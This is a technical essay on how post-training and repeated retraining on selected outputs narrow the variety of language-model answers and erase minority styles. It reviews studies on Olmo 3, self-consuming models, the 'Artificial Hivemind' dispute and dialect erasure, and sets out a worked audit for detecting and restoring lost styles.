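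Earlier studies often attributed the loss of variety to preference tuning. In the Think lineage, DPO removed only 4 points, because supervised fine-tuning had left little variety to remove. DPO removed more in Instruct, where more variety remained. Preference tuning was therefore not the main cause in this family, and its effect depended on how much variety earlier training had left. It may still have contributed indirectly. The Instruct examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, so Olmo may have inherited a narrowness that preference tuning caused in GPT-4.

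The Instruct figure of −38 is relative to the base model, but Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 points. The second round of fine-tuning therefore raised variety by 24 points. This suggests that training on broader data can restore variety, though nobody checked whether the answers that came back were the ones that had disappeared.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but improved much less. They solved 50–61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for Think. On PRISM prompts, a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred their answers to the base model's only 52–63% of the time, compared with over 90% for the final models in the other lineages. Five of the six learned from rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, so their results provide little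 evidence about reinforcement learning on human tastes.

The researchers suspected that writing out the reasoning might narrow the Think models' answers, so they also ran these models with reasoning switched off. On PRISM, variety rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, while the base model scored 0.408. They conclude that training had changed the models' weights and that no setting at answer time can recover the loss. Their results for summaries do not fit this conclusion, since variety roughly doubled on all three sets of articles and posts. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been of little use.

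### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model that makes many different mistakes looks varied, and training that removes the mistakes lowers its variety without any loss to users. To distinguish this from a loss of variety among correct answers, the researchers measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all of a model's answers and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls among all the answers but not among the correct ones, the training has mainly removed errors.

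The share of the loss that remained among the correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of words, so most of the loss there was a real narrowing. It was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and under 10% on another.

This calculation is impossible for response style, because a blunt answer and a gentle one can both be correct. An unknown part of the 78% loss on PRISM is therefore an improvement, because some of the base model's variety was probably rambling or irrelevant text.

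Even a perfect version of the measure would not identify a lost minority style. The researchers point out that they can detect when a model's answers become more alike but not which perspectives have disappeared. A model could score well by giving 16 different pieces of advice in the same gentle tone, while a model that wrote eight blunt and eight gentle versions of the same advice could score badly despite keeping both styles.

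Counting different words is an even less reliable way to measure variety. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A third measure checks whether answers contradict one another. By that measure, the Think model's answers on PRISM still conflicted slightly more than they agreed, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or inconsistency. All of these measures concern variety within one model. A 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind" argued that different companies' models also converge, but that claim is disputed.

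### Fine-tuning can preserve the mix it receives

The large losses at supervised fine-tuning do not mean that imitation always narrows a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. They compared the chance that two answers from a model would be the same to the chance that two people in the group would agree.

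Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from the human level. One model started close to that level, but early in training on one survey it gave matching answers more than twice as often as people did, before it returned to near that level.

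Skobelev and colleagues also prove a general limit. If C(p) is the chance that two responses from the target population match, and C(q) is the same chance for the model, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

As a model gets closer to its target, its variety must approach the target's, but in a selection pipeline the target is the set of responses that survived the filter. The survey models also received a description of the group in every prompt and answers from real members of that group, while a team that trains on unlabelled surviving responses has neither.

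### Retraining on selected outputs

Many companies train each new model partly on an older model's responses that users or reward models picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when this cycle repeats. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public data set that other developers can train on.

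In their model, each round draws K responses, and a user picks response x with probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^r(x), up to a constant, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t × r(x)). One run of RLHF with β = 1/t gives the same result. Ten rounds of picking and retraining therefore magnify the majority as much as preference tuning with β = 0.1, without training a reward model.

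The selection rule is also the same as best-of-n with Gumbel noise, so the earlier example applies here. M starts at 30%, and its reward is 1 lower than P's.

| Rounds of retraining | 2 responses per pick | 4 responses per pick | Very many responses per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 2 | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

After one round, M is still common enough that a careful team could find it, but five rounds of the same modest penalty nearly eliminate it. In the long run, only the responses with the highest reward remain.

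Ferbach and colleagues also ran the cycle on small pictures of ten kinds of object. They kept the pictures a classifier was most confident about, without deliberately favouring any kind of object. Over ten rounds, some kinds became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. CacheRL's quality filter had a similar side effect.

This model assumes that all users have the same preferences. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let preferences differ between users. They prove that the cycle still leaves only the responses with the highest average utility. They also prove that this outcome is unstable, because a small change in the rewards can change which responses survive.

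However, Zhao and colleagues draw the variation in taste separately for each response, so no user in their model consistently prefers M. The outcome can change if some users do. Suppose every minority user picks an M answer whenever there is one, and every majority user picks P whenever possible. If the model writes M with probability q, M's share of the picks is

0.85 × q^K + 0.15 × (1 − (1 − q)^K).

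When M is rare, this is close to 0.15 × K × q, so M dies out if users see six responses or fewer and survives if they see seven or more. With four responses, its share falls from 30% to 12%, then 6%, then 3%. With 16, it settles between 13% and 14%, close to the minority's share of users. A large K makes M disappear faster when everyone shares one reward, but helps preserve M when users choose by their own tastes. Most chat services show one or two responses at a time, which is too few to keep M from dying out.

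### Mixing in reference data

A more dependable remedy is to add reference data from outside the cycle, which may be human writing or responses from the original model. If reference data makes up a share α of each round's training data and picks make up the rest, M's share can never fall below α times its share of the reference data.

With four responses per pick, and reference data that are 30% M, the example settles as follows:

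- With 25% reference data, M keeps about 12%.
- With 50%, it keeps about 20%.
- With 76%, it keeps about 26%.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the cycle converges to a single stable outcome when α, the share of reference data, is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of responses per pick. That means more than half for two responses and more than three-quarters for four. It is not known whether the cycle always converges with less. It does in the two-style example, so a team that cannot use that much reference data may still benefit from a smaller share.

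In Ferbach and colleagues' picture experiment, a mixture of two-thirds real pictures and one-third selected pictures kept the ten kinds of object about equally common, and the average reward still rose. But reference data can preserve a style only if they contain it. If a team takes its reference data from a model that has already lost M, or runs the data through the filter that removed M, the mixture will keep M missing.

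### When users' tastes change too

All these calculations assume that users' tastes stay fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' tastes as a list of numbers that moves slightly each round towards the average features of the model's output. They cite evidence that writing with a language model changes the tone and vocabulary of people's texts, and that biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions.

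If the model trains only on the responses users pick, almost any style can take over. Once a style has a large enough lead, the model writes it more often and users come to prefer it, so they pick it even more. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The winning style may not be the one users would have liked best at the start, so an early cut that gives P a temporary lead could decide the outcome. But if every round includes enough reference data, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

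Their model has a single set of tastes for all users, so it cannot show whether a minority would resist the drift. If minority users did adapt, a later survey would find them fairly content with P. The company could discover the loss only if it had a record, from before the cycle began, of what those users liked and what its model could write.

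## Checking a pipeline for lost styles and bringing them back

Overall approval can rise while a minority loses the style it likes, so a team has to look for lost styles directly. It can audit the pipeline by measuring a style's share of the responses after each stage and, if the share falls, finding out why. Researchers have already used most parts of this audit separately.

### The steps of an audit

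1. Name the groups and styles to follow. Define each style by features that a person could check, such as "gives the recommendation in the first sentence".
2. Record each style's share of the responses after every stage, using the same prompts each time.
3. Whenever the pipeline cuts a style, log how many people in each group had rated it and how they rated it.
4. Insert responses that minority users have already rated highly, and record where the pipeline drops them.
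5. Replay each cut with the same ratings under a different criterion.
6. Ask the final model for the style, and have minority users judge the result.

The second step requires a saved copy of the model after each training stage, like the copies of Olmo 3 that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared.

Inserting responses matters most when the model rarely writes in the minority style, because the team would otherwise learn little about how later stages treat it. It helps to insert pairs of responses with the same content, one written in P and the other in M. If the filter passes most of the P versions and drops most of the M versions, the style explains the difference. The team should remove the inserted responses before training, or those responses will change the model the team is trying to check.

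The team can ask the model for the style to find out whether it has lost the ability to write that way or only stopped doing so by default. If the model still writes good M answers on request, a setting or an instruction can restore them. Otherwise the team needs an older model or new training data.

### A worked audit

Suppose an audit of the service in the example finds these shares for M:

| Stage | M's share | Fall in percentage points | Proportional loss |
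|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | 20% | – | – |
| After the reward-model filter | 12% | 8 | 40% |
| After elimination on user ratings | 3% | 9 | 75% |
| Answers from the trained model | 0.1% | 2.9 | 97% |

The team should investigate training first. M's share falls by the fewest percentage points at that stage, but M becomes 30 times rarer, compared with four times rarer during elimination.

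The next step is to check the log. Suppose it shows that the training data include 400 comparisons between P and M, 60 of them by minority users. M won 45 of those 60 and 119 of the other 340, or 41% overall. The example's approval rates would produce these results if users who approve of both answers, or of neither, choose at random. Preference tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply M's odds by (0.41/0.59)¹⁰, or about 0.026, and reduce its share from 3% to about 0.08%. The pooled comparisons are therefore enough to explain the loss.

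To tell loss by criterion from loss by thin evidence, the team reruns the decision using only the minority's comparisons. M won 45 of these 60 comparisons. If minority users had no preference, M would win at least that many only about once in 15,000 times. The team already had enough evidence that these users prefer M to P, so this is loss by criterion, caused by pooling everyone's choices.

If the log contained only six minority comparisons and M won four, the replay would be inconclusive, because a fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34% of the time. The team would have to collect more minority comparisons and replay the decision. If M then won clearly, a team that had meant to keep each group's favourite would have lost this one because it had too little data. If M still didn't win, it probably wasn't the minority's favourite.

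Fixing training alone would leave M at 3%, and fixing elimination alone would leave it at about 0.4%, because training would still reduce it from 12%. The team has to fix both before the next cycle. If the new model writes the next set of candidates, M will start at 0.1%, and someone who audits only that cycle will attribute the loss to M's absence from the candidates.

Small shares are hard to measure accurately. If M's true share is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. Classification errors can also hide a loss. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of M answers but mistakes 1% of other answers for M. If M's true share fell thirtyfold during training, from 3% to 0.1%, the measured share would fall only about threefold, from 3.7% to 1.1%. People should therefore check a sample of the answers that the classifier labels as M.

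### Choosing a baseline

A team that has not yet defined its styles might start by measuring how similar a model's answers are. The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. They asked more than 70 language models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

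For comparison, random pairs of answers to different questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline is too easy to beat. One pair might contain a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary, so they would score much higher even if their ideas differed.

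A stricter baseline uses pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs were found in two ways, by having a language model label each answer's main idea and by clustering the answers' embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
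| Same question, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, whatever the idea | not given | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some of the effect remains. Same-question pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may understate the effect because it consists of models' answers, which include any stylistic habits the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

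They also dispute the claim that the time metaphors form two groups. "River" appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original project, while weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. One dominant idea with many rare ones is hardly evidence of great variety. This pattern still matters for minority styles, because an average similarity score cannot distinguish a pool with a few very different answers from a pool of mild variations on one answer.

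The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the similarity remained under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and originally concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p may not increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to present training as one part of the solution and describe the cross-question figure as a reference for scale, "not a matched baseline".

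Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. All five usually increased the variety of the embeddings. The most effective, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of that variety. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings. However, the share of answers with no identifiable main idea roughly doubled, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Nobody rated the quality of the answers.

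*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging about prompting and sampling. It tested ten models and found that methods applied at answer time had limited effects on variety. These effects depended on the model and often reduced quality. New prompts are easy to try, but a team should count the M answers they produce instead of relying on a variety score.

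Comparing models with people avoids the problem of a weak baseline. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with human writers on two tasks. The models' mathematics problems were 41–112% more similar to one another than the human writers' problems were. Their comments on essays were 27–50% more similar, rising to 48–59% after the researchers masked superficial differences. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models were also more uniform than people on creativity tests, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. The size of the difference in everyday conversation is still unknown.

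In an audit, the baseline should differ from the answers being checked only in what the team wants to test. To find out whether a stage removed M, the team should compare answers to the same prompts from before and after that stage. To find out whether a model offers less variety than people do, it should compare the model's answers with people's answers to the same prompts. Variety is not always the aim. As *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out, personalization can favour some uniformity, and a user who asks for M should get it every time.

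Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward-model scores matched the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed more. Inserted M answers are likely to divide raters, so their scores may be less reliable. Part of the weaker match may be statistical, since answers that divide raters often have middling averages, which are hard for any scorer to rank.

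### Measuring style separately from meaning

Most embeddings mainly represent meaning, so they can miss the loss of a style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured style and meaning separately in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. Their study covers more than 880,000 texts and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

They described each text's complexity with five features:

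- the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same
- how unpredictable the choice of words is
- the ratio of different words to all words
- the number of words that appear only once
- the average distance between grammatically linked words

They first measured how much these features varied between texts each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The timing does not prove that language models caused the decline. The amount of AI-written text helped predict later changes in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles.

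Their experiment is a better model for an audit. They had three language models rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. They then compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite to check meaning, and the variance in complexity before and after rewriting to check style.

Across all their data, 87% of the meaning scores were above 0.95, while the variance in complexity fell by a statistically significant 21–50% across data sets and models. Of 12 combinations of model, instruction and text type that they report in detail, the variance fell significantly in ten and by a smaller amount in one. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose, but not significantly.

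The high meaning scores also show that a change of style has little effect on these embeddings. Suppose two answers with the same advice have a similarity of 0.97 if they are in the same style and 0.95 if one is in P and the other in M. If M then fell from 20% to 0.1% of the pool, the pool's average similarity would rise by less than 0.01.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, politics and personality from authors' original texts. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers' scores fell by 5 to 9 points out of 100. The classifiers also erred in a consistent direction, more often attributing rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. A team should therefore check both how much the remaining answers vary and which groups' styles they resemble.

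A high meaning score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged, so people should read some of the pairs in an audit. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

A drop in variance doesn't prove that M has disappeared, because variance can also fall when P answers become more alike. A team that knows which features define M should count them directly. If it doesn't know them, it could use embeddings designed to represent style, as *Narrative Flattening* (2026) does to compare stories by language models with stories by people.

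Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, counted features directly to study what they call "cultural ghosting", in which a model keeps a text's message but removes signs of the writer's variety of English. For example, a model might change "Kindly do the needful", which is common in Indian professional English, to "Please complete the task". They listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and had five small open models rewrite 1,490 texts. When told to make the text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53% of the markers. They removed politeness markers most often, at 72%, compared with 37% for vocabulary.

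The reported share of markers lost is only 10%, apparently because it averages over many texts that had no markers to lose. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers, so more than half had none. An audit could understate the loss in the same way if it included prompts where M could not appear, such as requests for a single number.

Instructing models to preserve regional expressions reduced average erasure by 29% without lowering the meaning score. But in one model, the share of cases where a marker survived without its social meaning rose from 8% to 23%, as when "kindly" remained but no longer conveyed respect for rank. No speakers of these varieties judged the results. A model could similarly pass a classifier by adding a few blunt phrases to a gentle answer, so minority users should judge the last step of the audit.

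### Estimating a group's ratings from a few labels

Replaying a cut may require more minority ratings than the team has. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose a way to combine a small number of human ratings with many cheap ones from a language model:

1. Have the language model rate every item.
2. Collect some human ratings at random.
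3. Train a simple model to predict, from a rater's demographic traits, how far the language model's rating will be from that person's.
4. Collect more human ratings, mainly where the predicted error is large, and update the predictions after each batch.
5. For each group, correct the language model's average using the differences between the human ratings and its own. Human ratings that were less likely to enter the sample get more weight.

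Suppose a language model predicts that minority users will approve of 60% of M answers. The team collects 40 ratings from minority users, and approval is on average 30 percentage points higher than the model predicted for the same answers. Adding this difference to the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

This is more precise than averaging the 40 ratings only if the language model partly predicts which answers people will like. When the approval rate is 0.90, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the differences between ratings and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20, the estimate from 40 ratings is about as precise as an average of 90 ratings. If the differences vary more than the ratings do, the team should give the language model's predictions less weight.

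Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 1,000 ratings for each task and a limit of 200 human labels. People aged 50 and over were the smallest age group and the hardest for GPT-5.2 to predict. The table shows the average error in that group's estimated rating, in percentage points, and the average number of labels from the group.

| Method | Politeness: error | Politeness: labels | Offensiveness: error | Offensiveness: labels |
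|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from the language model alone | 11.5 | none | 24.5 | none |
| Correction with random sampling | 13.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 21.6 |
| Correction with targeted sampling | 11.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 25.8 |

For offensiveness, nearly all the improvement came from correcting the language model with human ratings, and targeting the sample added little. Across all three age groups, targeted sampling had larger average errors than random sampling (7.1 vs. 6.4 points for politeness and 6.0 vs. 3.9 for offensiveness). The method is therefore useful mainly when a team cares most about a group that the language model predicts badly.

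Targeting also allocates labels by predicted error rather than group size. In the offensiveness task, Black raters supplied an average of 6.8 labels, compared with 9.0 under random sampling. A team that wants to protect a small group should set a minimum number of labels for it. In simulations, targeting outperformed random sampling only when people labelled at least 20% of the items, so a team with a smaller budget should sample at random within each group.

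The results also show the danger of having a model stand in for minority users. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness while role-playing a person from each group, its confidence intervals for people aged 35–49 missed the true average in all 20 trials.

### Letting dropped styles return

If the pipeline dropped a style on too little evidence, a re-entry trial may be enough to bring it back. The service shows the style to a limited number of users and restores it if it does well. If the style was dropped because the selection criterion ranked it last, the team has to change the criterion first.

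A re-entry trial can be much smaller than the original one, because by then P and Q usually have thousands of ratings and only M's average is uncertain. Suppose the service shows M to 20 minority users and restores it if its average minus the fixed 95% radius is above 0.45, Q's approval rate in that group. M needs 16 approvals, which it would get about 96% of the time. A style that only 40% of minority users like would pass about once in 3,000 trials. The team should count only the new ratings, because elimination tends to bias a dropped style's earlier average downward.

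This assumes the service can identify minority users. If it can't, it would need about 133 randomly chosen users to get 20 minority ratings, and a way to identify those ratings afterwards. The 113 majority users in the trial would give about 34 fewer approvals than if they saw P.

The trial also needs answers in M. A model that writes in M 0.1% of the time would need about 1,000 responses to produce one, so the team should ask it for M directly. Navneet and colleagues tested two other methods on rewritten texts. Generating five versions and choosing the one with the best balance of meaning and surviving markers reduced erasure by 31%. Forcing the model to copy markers from the original reduced it by 47% in a test on 200 texts. Both methods need a source text that still contains the style.

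An archive can supply the material for restoring a dropped style. For each one, the team would store the instruction that produced it, some example answers, the ratings by group and the model version. A million answers of 2,000 characters each take up about 2 gigabytes, and a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An old model is therefore easy to store, but running it requires extra hardware and continued safety work. Old answers may contain outdated facts, so the team should use them only as examples of style. Ratings by group can reveal personal information, which is a reason to delete individual records once the team has the totals. An archive can't restore a style that never entered the pool.

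An expiry date makes an elimination temporary. The style gets another trial after a fixed period, or sooner if the team changes the model or the criterion, or if the mix of users changes. This protects against unnoticed mistakes, but retesting takes more ratings as the number of dropped styles grows. If 40 eliminations expire every month and each style needs 20 minority ratings, retesting takes 800 a month. A service that collects 10,000 ratings a month from ordinary traffic gets about 1,500 from the minority, so more than half of those would go to styles that are probably poor.

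The team can reduce this burden by doubling the wait after each failed trial. A style that returns after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 months has five trials in 31 months, instead of the 31 it would have with monthly trials. The team can also use the audit log to decide which styles to bring back first. It should start with styles that few minority users had rated before the cut. A style that 100 minority users rated badly can wait until the model or the users change.
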